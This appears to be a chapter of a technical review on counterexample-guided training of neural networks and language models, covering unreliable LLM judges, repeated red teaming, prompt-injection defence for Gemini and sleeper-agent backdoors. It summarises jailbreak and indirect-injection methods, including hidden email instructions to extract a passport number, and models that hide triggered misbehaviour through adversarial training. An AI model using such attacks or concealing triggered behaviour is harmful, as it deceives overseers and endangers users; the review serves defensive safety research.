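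Real images may not contain such a direct conflict, and better searches have recovered some of what was lost. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) combine the kinds of change in a single search, which tries one move of each kind at every step and keeps the one that raises the model's loss most. Their CIFAR10 network withstood all three kinds of attack on 47.0% of test images, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

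Croce and Hein (2022) found that training doesn't need to include every kind of change. They fine-tuned networks on two kinds, small changes to every pixel and large changes to a few pixels, and the networks also became robust to a third kind, changes of limited overall length. The linear case helps explain why. A linear classifier that withstands two sets of changes also withstands every weighted average of a change from one and a change from the other, because a linear score is lowest at one of the extremes. Those averages include many changes of the third kind. Networks are not linear, but the result carried over well enough that three epochs of fine-tuning could make an already robust CIFAR10 network resistant to all three kinds, though it lost some of its original robustness.

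## False, unsolvable and unlabelled counterexamples

A severe counterexample that is unlike all the others can still be useless for training. The input may not violate the specification, there may be no output that would satisfy the specification, or the learner may have no way to tell which output would.

### Failed proofs

Verifiers for neural networks often save time by checking a simplified version of the network. A common simplification, called a relaxation, lets each ReLU unit output any value in a small region around the true one. If the relaxed network meets the specification, so does the real one, but the real network may still meet a specification that the relaxed one fails.

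Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two units that both compute max(0, x). Its satisfaction function is 0.2 plus the first unit's output minus the second's, so it equals 0.2 everywhere. The usual relaxation treats the units separately and allows each any output from 0 to 0.5 at x = 0. If the first output were 0 and the second 0.5, the function would be −0.3, so the verifier finds an apparent violation at x = 0.

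Running the real network at x = 0 shows that the violation is false. The verifier in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) runs this check on each candidate counterexample. If the candidate is false, the verifier finds units whose relaxed output differs from the real one and makes them exact. In the example, splitting the second unit into the cases x ≥ 0 and x < 0 proves that the function never falls below 0.2. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) also uses false counterexamples to decide where to split the problem next.

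A false counterexample can therefore help the verifier, but the learner can still propose the same model again, as in the stalled runs with contraction metrics. Preciado calls the points that a failed grid check returns "diagnostic points", and counts one as a counterexample only if a rigorous bound proves that the condition fails there.

Raising the training margin along with the verifier's requirement diverged on the coarse grid, and it can fail even if only the metric's scale changes. Suppose a valid metric has a satisfaction function of at least 0.05 everywhere, but some grid point is below the required 0.08. Tripling the metric raises the lowest value to 0.15, enough for the new training margin, but also triples the verifier's requirement to 0.24, so the verifier rejects it again. Preciado proves that this cycle can repeat forever if the class contains every enlarged version of the metric,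 which the class in the main experiments generally doesn't.

### Mistaken judges

No calculation settles whether a chatbot's flagged reply violates the specification, so someone has to read it. False flags also do more damage with chatbots, because training on them changes replies that were acceptable.

Several recent studies compared automated judges with people. *SARSteer* (2025) reports a comparison on 500 replies from models that take audio input. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) covers AI agents in settings such as a medical practice, with and without memory of earlier tasks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested a group of judge models on replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

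| Replies judged | Acceptable replies flagged | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Audio models, *SARSteer* | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| Agents without memory, *Remembering More, Risking More* | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Agents with memory, *Remembering More, Risking More* | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| Replies to jailbreaks, Maple and colleagues | 37.9% | 16.4% |

The two rows for agents come from the same judge, so its error rate depends heavily on what it is judging. The jailbreak figures also suggest this. A judge that flags 37.9% of acceptable replies, and a larger share of violations, must flag at least 37.9% of all replies. In the benchmark, the judges flagged only 18.65% of replies to jailbreaks, so they can't have wrongly flagged acceptable replies at the rate measured beforehand. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that errors differ between the models being judged, and that jailbreak studies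 rarely report them for each model. In one example, two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

Even a low error rate becomes a problem when violations are rare. For example, a judge reviewing 10,000 replies might catch 95% of violations and wrongly flag 4.5% of acceptable replies, which is about as good as the best judge in the table.

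| True violations | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 405 | 70% |
| 100 | 95 | 446 | 18% |
| 10 | about 10 | 450 | 2% |

As training succeeds, it moves down the rows of this table. In early rounds, most flagged replies are real violations. In later rounds, nearly all are acceptable replies that the judge flagged by mistake, and further training mostly teaches the model to avoid them.

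*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relation between the share of replies flagged, p, and the true share of violations, θ:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the share of violations that the judge catches and q₀ is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves this for the true share:

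θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the middle row of the table, p is 5.4% and the formula recovers the true 1%. But the result is very sensitive to q₀. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable replies instead of 4.5%, the same p would mean a true share of only 0.45%. Auditing a few hundred replies isn't enough to reliably distinguish these two error rates. The formula also corrects only the total, so it doesn't help the learner find which 95 of the 541 flags are real violations.

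Searching harder makes false counterexamples more likely, because a search keeps whatever the judge flags. Best-of-N, a common attack, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a prompt, stopping when the judge flags a reply. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies and its errors are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing a false counterexample even if the model never misbehaves.

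*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit of 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged. By its counts, people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, though the paper mistakenly prints that percentage next to the harmless replies. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, other judges did little better than guessing. For unaltered requests, one widely used judge was right 45% of the time on one model's replies and 58% on another's. In one comparison of attacks, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false flags.

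These judges would score higher on a full set of replies, which would include many obvious refusals. But a training loop uses the flagged replies, so accuracy on those is what matters. Using several judges does not reliably fix the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Having people check a sample of the flagged replies in each round is slower, but it measures the error on the replies used for training.

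An audit can overstate a judge's error rate if its labels cover only some of the errors the judge looks for. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a test in which a judge looked for errors in answers based on supplied documents. Reviewers examined 25 flags that looked false because the answers avoided an error the researchers had planted. None was clearly a false alarm, and in 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error.

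### Inputs that no model could get right

A search for the inputs with the highest error can find ones on which every possible model fails. For example, if a searcher designs mazes for an agent to solve, the easiest way to make the agent fail is to wall off the exit, but training in that maze teaches the agent nothing. In program synthesis, the fitting solver can detect such a case because no values fit the stored inputs, and the loop then stops. Gradient descent has no comparable test, so training continues.

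Methods that design training environments avoid this by maximising *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score and the current one:

regret(θ, x) = best score that any agent could get in x − score of the current agent in x

If the exit is walled off, a good agent and the current one both score 0, so the regret is 0. If the maze has a long detour and a good agent would score 0.9 where the current one scores 0.2, the regret is 0.7. A search for the lowest score picks the walled-off maze, while a search for the highest regret picks the one with the detour.

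The best achievable score is usually unknown. PAIRED, a method from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), estimates it by training a second agent, the antagonist, in the same environments as the first, the protagonist. The estimated regret is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. A third model learns to design environments where this gap is large. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) explains that these environments are difficult but not impossible, because the antagonist can succeed in them. ACCEL, a later method, randomly changes high-regret environments to find new ones.

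If a maze is solvable but both agents fail in it, the estimated regret is zero, so the estimate does not direct the search back to that maze until the antagonist improves.

Some regret is also impossible to remove. For example, two mazes may look identical from the inside but have exits on opposite sides, and the agent may have time to try only one side. An agent that knew which maze it was in would score 1, but one that has to guess scores 0.5 on average, so its regret is 0.5 in both mazes however long it trains. A search for the highest regret will then never choose another maze where the agent's regret is 0.3 but it could still improve.

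Selecting environments by regret excludes impossible tasks, but the learner can't always reduce a large regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that training on the environments with the highest regret can therefore stall. The paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, continued to learn after ordinary regret training had stopped improving.

If a program generates the inputs, its designers can exclude unsolvable ones from the start. Nugent and Deng, who train vision models on generated scenes, point out that without such exclusions the worst case would just be an ambiguous picture. Their program limits how much of a chair other objects may hide, because a viewer who sees only the legs can't tell what the object is. It places human figures where nothing blocks them, and it counts pose errors only for visible joints. Surfaces have a checkerboard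 pattern, whose distortion reveals their shape.

Under these rules, moving one object slightly can force the program to put another somewhere else, which makes the worst scenes harder to find. The rules also exclude mostly hidden chairs from the worst-case figures, though a robot in a real room will sometimes come across them.

### A flag without a correction

The learner also needs to know the correct output. A user who marks a chatbot's reply as wrong usually doesn't write a better one. Braverman and colleagues study this kind of feedback, in which the searcher returns an input that the model gets wrong without giving the correct answer.

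For a finite class with Littlestone dimension d, a learner that sees the correct answers needs on the order of d queries on average. Without them, the number can rise to the order of

d × k × log k

where k is the number of possible answers. Both results assume a symmetric searcher, whose choice would stay the same if the proposal and the target swapped roles. For some classes, no learner can do better than this larger number.

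The example behind that lower bound shows where the factor comes from. Suppose the target is three secret whole numbers from 0 to 100, and an input is three whole numbers in the same range. Each secret number is multiplied by the matching input number, and the correct answer is the remainder when the sum of the products is divided by 101. There are about 1.03 million possible targets, and at a typical input they are spread evenly over the 101 possible answers.

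If the learner sees the correct answer, only about one candidate in 101 remains, so three counterexamples are usually enough to get from a million candidates down to one. If it learns only that its own answer was wrong, 100 of every 101 candidates remain, and it needs about 1,390 counterexamples, more than 460 times as many. In general, if seeing the correct answer divides the number of candidates by k, learning only that an answer was wrong removes 1/k of them, so the learner needs about k log k times as many counterexamples.

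When only two answers are possible, flagging one as wrong reveals the correct one, so a flag is as informative as supplying the correct answer. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this to update the safety rules that block dangerous actions by AI agents. Users mark each recorded session as safe or unsafe. A session the rules wrongly blocked or wrongly allowed is a counterexample, and its mark shows what the rules should have done. On 291 sessions, the rules stopped changing after four or five rounds.

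Labels can also be incomplete. In Ma and colleagues' work, the rules apply to single actions, but users label whole sessions. A safe label means that every action in the session was safe, while an unsafe label means only that at least one was dangerous. Ma and colleagues compare many sessions to find properties that are common in unsafe sessions and rare in safe ones.

A chatbot has so many possible replies that the bound for unlabelled counterexamples is too large to be useful. Real learners do better than the worst case because replies are related. If a user flags a reply that dates an event to 1911, other replies with that date are probably wrong too. But the flag leaves every other year possible, while the correction "it was 1912" identifies the right one. Asking users to correct a reply, or to choose between two, can help far more than collecting more flags.

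In red teaming, developers often supply the missing answer by training the model to refuse every prompt that drew a harmful reply. The only choice is then between answering and refusing, so flagging a prompt is enough to show which the model should do, provided the flag is correct.

### Specifications without a right answer

Sometimes the learner can't work out the correct output because the specification doesn't settle it. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in the OpenAI Model Spec, the public document describing how OpenAI's models should behave. They split the August 2026 release into 405 rules and had a language model search groups of related rules for conflicts. For each conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that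 nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. The model reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them.

In one of the five, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for use by another program. One rule requires the model to follow such instructions without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. In a second case, a user asks for explanatory comments on code that contains a syntax error and wants only the code back. The model must either leave the error in, which breaks the rule that code should run, or fix it, which breaks the rule against changing what the user didn't ask to change.

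If a judge applies both rules, these requests are counterexamples for any model. A search for violations will keep finding them, and changing the reply to satisfy one rule will make it break the other. The regret is zero because no other reply would do better.

One of the confirmed cases is less convincing because it doesn't seem to meet the researchers' own definition of a contradiction. A user who has put a child at risk asks the model to say that she is not a bad mother. Under one rule, the model *may* be polite to avoid making worries about self-image worse, and another rule forbids flattery. The model can decline to reassure her without breaking either rule.

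The search for contradictions also shows that false flags can far outnumber true ones when real conflicts are rare. When the same language model searched the same groups of rules without having to supply the evidence, it reported 221 conflicts, of which three were real. Exceptions or examples elsewhere in the document resolved most of the others. Requiring evidence raised the share of real conflicts from 1.4% to 38.5%. A similar requirement might help the judges in a training loop, although Xie and colleagues didn't test this.

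Outright contradictions seem rarer than rules that careful readers interpret differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote hundreds of thousands of requests that force a model to choose between two values. They had three language models judge whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with an earlier version of the Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the replies. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of them and o3 in 35.5%, so the number of counterexamples a loop finds would depend heavily on its judge.

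Most of the judges' disagreements were about what the rules meant. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot wrote one. One judge, o3, accepted the reply because it contained nothing false. Another, Claude 4 Sonnet, rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories conflicted with the rules on factual accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also found that all five models broke the rules on 9.7% of the requests where their replies differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. If the replies differ this much and none is acceptable, the rules may be at fault. But the 9.7% counts a reply as a violation only when at least two of the three judges objected, and the figure is 49.4% if one objection is enough. Xie and colleagues add that models can differ because of their training, and that a contradiction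 stays hidden if all the models resolve it the same way.

More training on such requests can't settle what the rules mean, but revising the rules can. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes choosing the set of rules C that minimises

max over situations s of D(C, s) + λΩ(C)

where D(C, s) is how much reasonable interpreters disagree when they apply the rules to situation s. The second term penalises undesirable rule sets, such as ones that are too long or too far from the original, and λ sets its weight. This is again a loop of search and correction, with the rules in the place of the model. For the sentence about Canberra, stating which of the two rules takes precedence would be enough, and the request could then serve as an ordinary counterexample.

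## Repeated red teaming of language models

When people or a judge can label replies reliably enough, a developer can run the loop on a language model for several rounds. After each search, the developer writes better replies to the prompts that made the model fail, or samples more replies from the model and keeps those the judge accepts, then trains the model on them. With reinforcement learning, the developer instead uses the judge's score as the reward.

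The effect of training on a round of red teaming depends on which models still fit the round's examples. If every counterexample is a harmful request that the model answered, and every correction is a refusal, then a model that refuses everything, including questions about the weather, fits all the examples. Adding one harmless request with a helpful answer rules that model out. Pairing a harmful request with a similar harmless one rules out more models, such as one that refuses whenever a certain word appears.

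### An injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) ran an early loop of this kind. One model added a sentence to a short story, and a classifier had to block every sentence in which a character was injured. The classifier was the model being trained, so a counterexample was an injurious sentence that it failed to block.

The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets. In the first round of attacks, contractors wrote failures by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far. To compare the classifiers, they removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so only the mix of examples changed.

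Contractors took about twice as long to find a failure in the last classifier as in the first. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The failures also became milder. In the worst one sampled from the first classifier, a character turned out to have lost a hand, while the worst from the last only implied that someone's father had died earlier. But this comparison relies on one researcher's ratings of just ten snippets per classifier. The research team could also still get direct injuries past its models by using different tricks from the contractors, so the longer search times partly reflect the limits of the people searching.

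During the attacks, a snippet describing an injury counted as a failure if the classifier put the chance of injury below 5%. The final filter blocked anything above about 0.2%. This gap works like a required margin, because some training examples were injuries the final filter would have blocked anyway.

The loop made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The first and last classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries and wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. That was acceptable for a story generator, which can generate another continuation, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests wouldn't be very useful.

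### Four rounds against a chatbot

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) replaced the contractors with an attacker model. The attacker and the target both started from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In each round, the attacker wrote prompts resembling its earlier successes, and one scoring model rated the target's replies for safety while another rated them for helpfulness. The table gives the share of replies that the safety model rated as violations.

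| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Harmful prompts published by Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

More than half of the improvement came in the first round. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because the loop no longer produced enough new training data, although violations remained. On the hand-written set, human raters found a smaller improvement than the safety model did, with the violation rate falling from 17.2% to 8.0%. The safety model had counted too many violations before training and too few afterwards. It also undercounted violations by ChatGPT, which wasn't trained on its scores, so the undercount can't be entirely because the target model adapted to the safety model.

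Much of the target's training data came from prompts it had handled well. A prompt that drew an unsafe reply became an example for the attacker, while the target trained only on replies that scored well for both safety and helpfulness. In the middle rounds the researchers sampled one reply per prompt, so the target couldn't train on a prompt it had just failed and learned from similar prompts instead. In the first round they also collected safer replies by adding a safety instruction, and in the last they sampled several replies per prompt.

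The helpfulness score kept bare refusals out of the training data. One refusal scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness. When a user wanted to know what to ask an accountant to skip taxes, the target model explained that this is illegal and suggested questions about legal tax savings. That reply scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it went into the training data. Over the four rounds, helpfulness fell by 3% to 4%.

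Ge and colleagues also tried attacks that append an optimised string of odd characters to a request. In the first round these drew more harmful replies than any other attack, but they were not the most useful to train on. They stopped working after one round of fine-tuning, and training on them improved safety on ordinary language only modestly.

### Generalising from one example

Developers may see only a few cases of a new attack before they have to respond. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter could learn from one example of an attack. They attacked three chatbots with six known methods. Each chatbot had a separate filter that read the prompt first. For each method that worked, a language model took one successful example and wrote up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained the filter on the imitations and ordinary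 questions.

The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for the original methods and more than 15-fold for altered versions. The imitations mattered more than the amount of training. When Peng and colleagues instead repeated the single observed example to make a training set of the same size, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with imitations. Text-matching rules written by a language model also stopped most attacks that used the original methods, but did much worse on the altered versions.

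Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold to keep refusals of ordinary questions near their original rate. Those questions came from chat logs that had already passed a screen for inappropriate content, and the filter was trained on questions from the same collection. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often the filter refuses harmless requests that resemble attacks. The approach also depends on noticing an attack soon enough, and it is poorly suited to settings where a single bad reply can cause serious harm.

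### Self-play

A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks can become very good at resisting those but remain weak against others. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a seed request, and the defender replies to the rewritten version. A judge scores the exchange, and both roles learn from it immediately.

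Liu and colleagues prove that every reply is safe if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. They assume that scores run from −1 to 1, that a negative score means an unsafe reply, and that a plain refusal scores 0. The result then follows in three steps:

1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0, so at equilibrium its average score is at least 0.
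2. If some prompt drew a reply with a negative score, the attacker could send only that prompt and push the average below 0.
3. The attacker would gain by doing so, which contradicts the equilibrium.

The proof assumes the attacker finds such a prompt whenever one exists, which would make the attacker a verifier. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning is only a falsifier, because it can miss prompts. The theorem also doesn't guarantee helpfulness, since a defender that refuses everything never scores below 0.

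Half of the seeds are harmless look-alikes of the harmful ones, included to discourage the defender from refusing everything. For example, one harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and its counterpart asks for one that reads public government files. The attacker disguises both and also earns a reward when the defender refuses the harmless one, so a wrongful refusal counts as a counterexample too.

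The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The last column is its win rate against GPT-4o on ordinary instructions.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.2% | 0.8% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 1.7% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary conversation | 50.5% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
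| Self-play and ordinary conversation | 37.2% | 3.1% | 38.1% |

When training included ordinary conversation, self-play prevented 133 more harmful answers per thousand harmful requests than training on fixed attacks, but caused 19 more wrongful refusals per thousand harmless ones. If disguised harmless requests were ten times as common as harmful requests, the extra refusals would outnumber the extra harmful answers prevented. Self-play also generated about 50% more training samples, which may account for some of its advantage.

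The trained model was still far from the safe equilibrium. An attack planned over several turns of conversation succeeded in 66% of cases, down from 76% before training.

In *TriPlay-RL*, the defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful reply, which encourages it to help safely when it can instead of refusing. After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks from one standard collection against the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6%. Its scores on reasoning and coding barely changed, but those tests don't measure wrongful refusals.

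The judge was trained in the same loop, and its accuracy depended heavily on its size. The 14-billion-parameter judge classified 98.2% of replies correctly into three classes. The 8-billion-parameter judge classified only 64.3% correctly, so the smaller defender learned from much less reliable rewards.

### Severe failures, borderline cases and look-alikes

A severe failure is usually easy to label, but it provides little information about where refusals should stop. A borderline case is more informative if it is labeled correctly, but more damaging if it is mislabeled. A harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one is an example of what the model should not refuse.

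As Ziegler and colleagues' classifier improved, their contractors increasingly submitted borderline injuries. The researchers could still produce severe injuries that the classifier missed, so blocking many borderline failures doesn't guarantee that the severe ones are gone. They also trained the classifier to reject snippets that contractors had marked "unsure". This is reasonable when a wrongful rejection does little harm, but harder to justify for a chatbot.

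Training on harmless requests that look harmful doesn't prevent wrongful refusals on its own. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by self-play without letting it reason privately before replying, and it answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless requests. The full method, which added private reasoning and ordinary conversation, raised this to 93.6%, still below the 98.4% before any of this training.

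The results also depend on the kind of harmless request tested. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model went from answering 95.6% of plainly worded harmless look-alikes to answering 96.3%, but it refused more of the disguised ones, so a developer who tested only plain wording would miss the increase in refusals.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of each kind of example. A controlled comparison would train copies of one model on equal numbers of severe failures, borderline cases and look-alikes, then measure each copy's harmful answers and wrongful refusals. Ge and colleagues came closest, but they varied the scores a reply needed to enter training, not the kind of prompt, and results stayed fairly stable across the range. Until someone runs that comparison, the safest choice is probably a mixture of clear violations and look-alikes, with borderline cases added only after people have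 checked their labels.

### Changing activations instead of text

Latent adversarial training avoids the slow search for harmful wording by searching inside the network. It changes the internal activations h(x) that a prompt x produces, and trains the model to give the desired reply y despite the change:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h(x) + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the activations and ε limits its size. Gradient descent can adjust δ directly, as it can the pixels of an image. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) cites related work in which robustness to continuous changes in the numerical representation of the input carried over to text attacks. But there may be no text that produces h(x) + δ. In that case, the model trains on a failure that no user could cause, and the correction may make it refuse too often.

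Liu and colleagues compared self-play with LLM-LAT, a method of this type. LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it also cut the share of harmless prompts the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4% on a standard test of prompts that resemble harmful ones. For a Qwen model, that share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. After self-play, both models answered about 95% or more. The drop to 0.4% may be due as much to the training settings as to the method, but a test of harmful prompts alone would have made the result look like a success.

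CircuitBreaker alters the internal representations that lead to harmful output. On the Qwen model, it preserved general ability but barely reduced the success rate of disguised harmful requests, from 30.3% to 29.7%.

### Larger models and more computation

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) mostly covers text classifiers, for which a program can check whether an attack has worked. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Size alone did not guarantee robustness. In spam detection, for instance, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

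The adversarial training used an attack that adds a short optimised string to the end of a text. Each round added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and the model then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered text. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total.

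Howe and colleagues then tested the models against a different attack from the one used in training. Training against the optimised strings also protected models of every size against a weaker attack. Training on random strings helped less against the optimised attack, lowering its success from above 95% to below 75% on small models and by less on large ones. For these classifiers, training on the more severe counterexamples gave a more general defence.

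The position of the string mattered too. When the attacker inserted it 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or levelled off. When the attacker put it at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. Changing only the position can therefore take an attack outside what the training covered.

They also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own. Larger models took more computation to attack, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. It is uncertain whether the trend holds for chatbots, because most of the evidence comes from classifiers.

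### Forgetting and replay

As with image classifiers, an update that fixes a new failure can bring back an old one, and it can also damage ordinary behaviour. *Replay* reduces this risk by keeping old examples in the training data. It is weaker than the stored list in program synthesis, because gradient descent can lower the average loss while some old failures return.

Replay also leaves less room for new failures. If a loop adds 200 examples to its pool in each round and samples from the pool evenly, the newest failures make up half of the examples it draws in round 2 but a tenth in round 10. Developers can compensate by using larger batches or sampling recent failures more often.

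Yun and colleagues pool the prompts from all rounds for the final safety training so that the order of the rounds doesn't affect the final model. An attack from the first round then counts as much as one from the last.

Ziegler and colleagues checked for forgetting by testing each classifier on the failures found against the others. The last classifier caught most of the failures that earlier ones had missed. The earlier classifiers missed the last one's failures nearly as often as it did. If training had introduced many new weaknesses, the earlier classifiers should have caught more of those failures, so most of the remaining weaknesses were there from the start.

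That check doesn't measure the effect of replay, because every new classifier trained on all the earlier data. In MART, the target model trained on newly written prompts, and violations on both fixed test sets still fell in every round. The new prompts imitated earlier successful ones, though, so they may have acted as a partial replay. Violations could also fall on average even if the model got worse on some prompts.

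A more direct comparison for ordinary behaviour comes from Liu and colleagues' self-play, where adding ordinary conversation raised the win rate from 21.0% to 38.1%, slightly above its level before training. It also raised the share of harmful requests answered from 27.2% to 37.2%, undoing some of the safety gain.

### Google's loop for Gemini

Google DeepMind used adversarial fine-tuning to make Gemini 2.5 more resistant to instructions hidden in material that it reads for a user. The developers built the training data in three steps:

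1. They generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and has access to simulated private data.
2. They ran automated attacks to find hidden instructions that made the model misuse a tool.
3. They generated safe replies by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept those that ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked.

In this setting, the right correction is usually to complete the user's task rather than refuse. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a malicious instruction, the model should still write the summary. The developers fine-tuned the model on these replies and also applied reinforcement learning. They kept some tools, including the calendar, out of the training data to test whether the defence carried over to them.

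Each attack in the table adapted to the model it was attacking and tried to extract a passport number.

| Tool and attack method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, learned attacker | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, search over random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, tree search | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, learned attacker | 96.8% | 59.6% |
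| Calendar, search over random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. The defence carried over to the calendar against two of the attack methods but hardly at all against tree search, which refines attacks written in natural language. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. However, greater capability had not reliably helped before. The developers had tested successive versions since early 2024 and sometimes found that models better at following instructions were easier to attack.

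Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust against old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that this test alone would have overstated Gemini 2.5's robustness. A developer who repeatedly attacks and updates a model needs to search for new attacks after every update, and also rerun the old ones to check for forgetting.

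Adding a warning after the untrusted text reduced the success rate of tree search on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had already limited the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in that test came from the warning. The warning told the model not to reveal private information, which would interfere when a user wants to share some.

Searching during training, as SecPO does, helps keep the attacks current, whereas a dataset built once goes stale as the model changes.

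### Behaviour that the search never triggers

A model can pass every test in the loop and still misbehave under a condition that no test includes. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a trigger appears. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the trigger can be as ordinary as the current year in the model's instructions.

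The planted behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models then looked safer in tests but still had the planted behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves on the real trigger and on a few prompts that resemble it. The search finds only the similar prompts, and training corrects the model's behavior on them. A model that never misbehaves fits the corrected examples, but so does one that misbehaves only on the exact trigger, so both remain in the candidate set. More examples without the trigger can't rule out the second model, however severe or varied they are.

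*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that deception that arises on its own will be even harder to remove, since training failed even when researchers knew about the behaviour and were targeting it. The experiment doesn't settle this, because researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, and behaviour that develops in ordinary training could be easier or harder to remove. The experiment does show that a model can perform well after adversarial training and still have a serious failure.

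Later work uses other methods to find the trigger. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI auditor identified a planted trigger, a fixed marker at the start of the user's message. The auditor could inspect the 12,000 fine-tuning examples, about half of which contained the marker. Such access is useful when a developer suspects that someone has tampered with the training data, but when behaviour arises without tampered data, there are no comparable examples for an auditor to find.

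*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares tools for detecting planted behaviour from a model's internal activations. Latent adversarial training has a related aim. It changes the activations, which might set off the behaviour even if nobody knows the trigger. If any of these methods reveals the trigger, the developer can add it to the training prompts, and a model that misbehaves only when it sees the trigger will no longer fit the examples.

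## When the loop ends in a proof

A search can miss a model's hidden trigger however long it runs. A proof that covers every input can't miss it, because the trigger is one of those inputs. A loop that ends with a verifier's acceptance gives such a proof if four premises hold:

1. The specification is a formula or a program, and it expresses the property that people care about.
2. The verifier is *sound*, which means that it never accepts a model that violates the specification.
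3. The verifier accepted this exact model.
4. The system in use behaves like the one the verifier checked.

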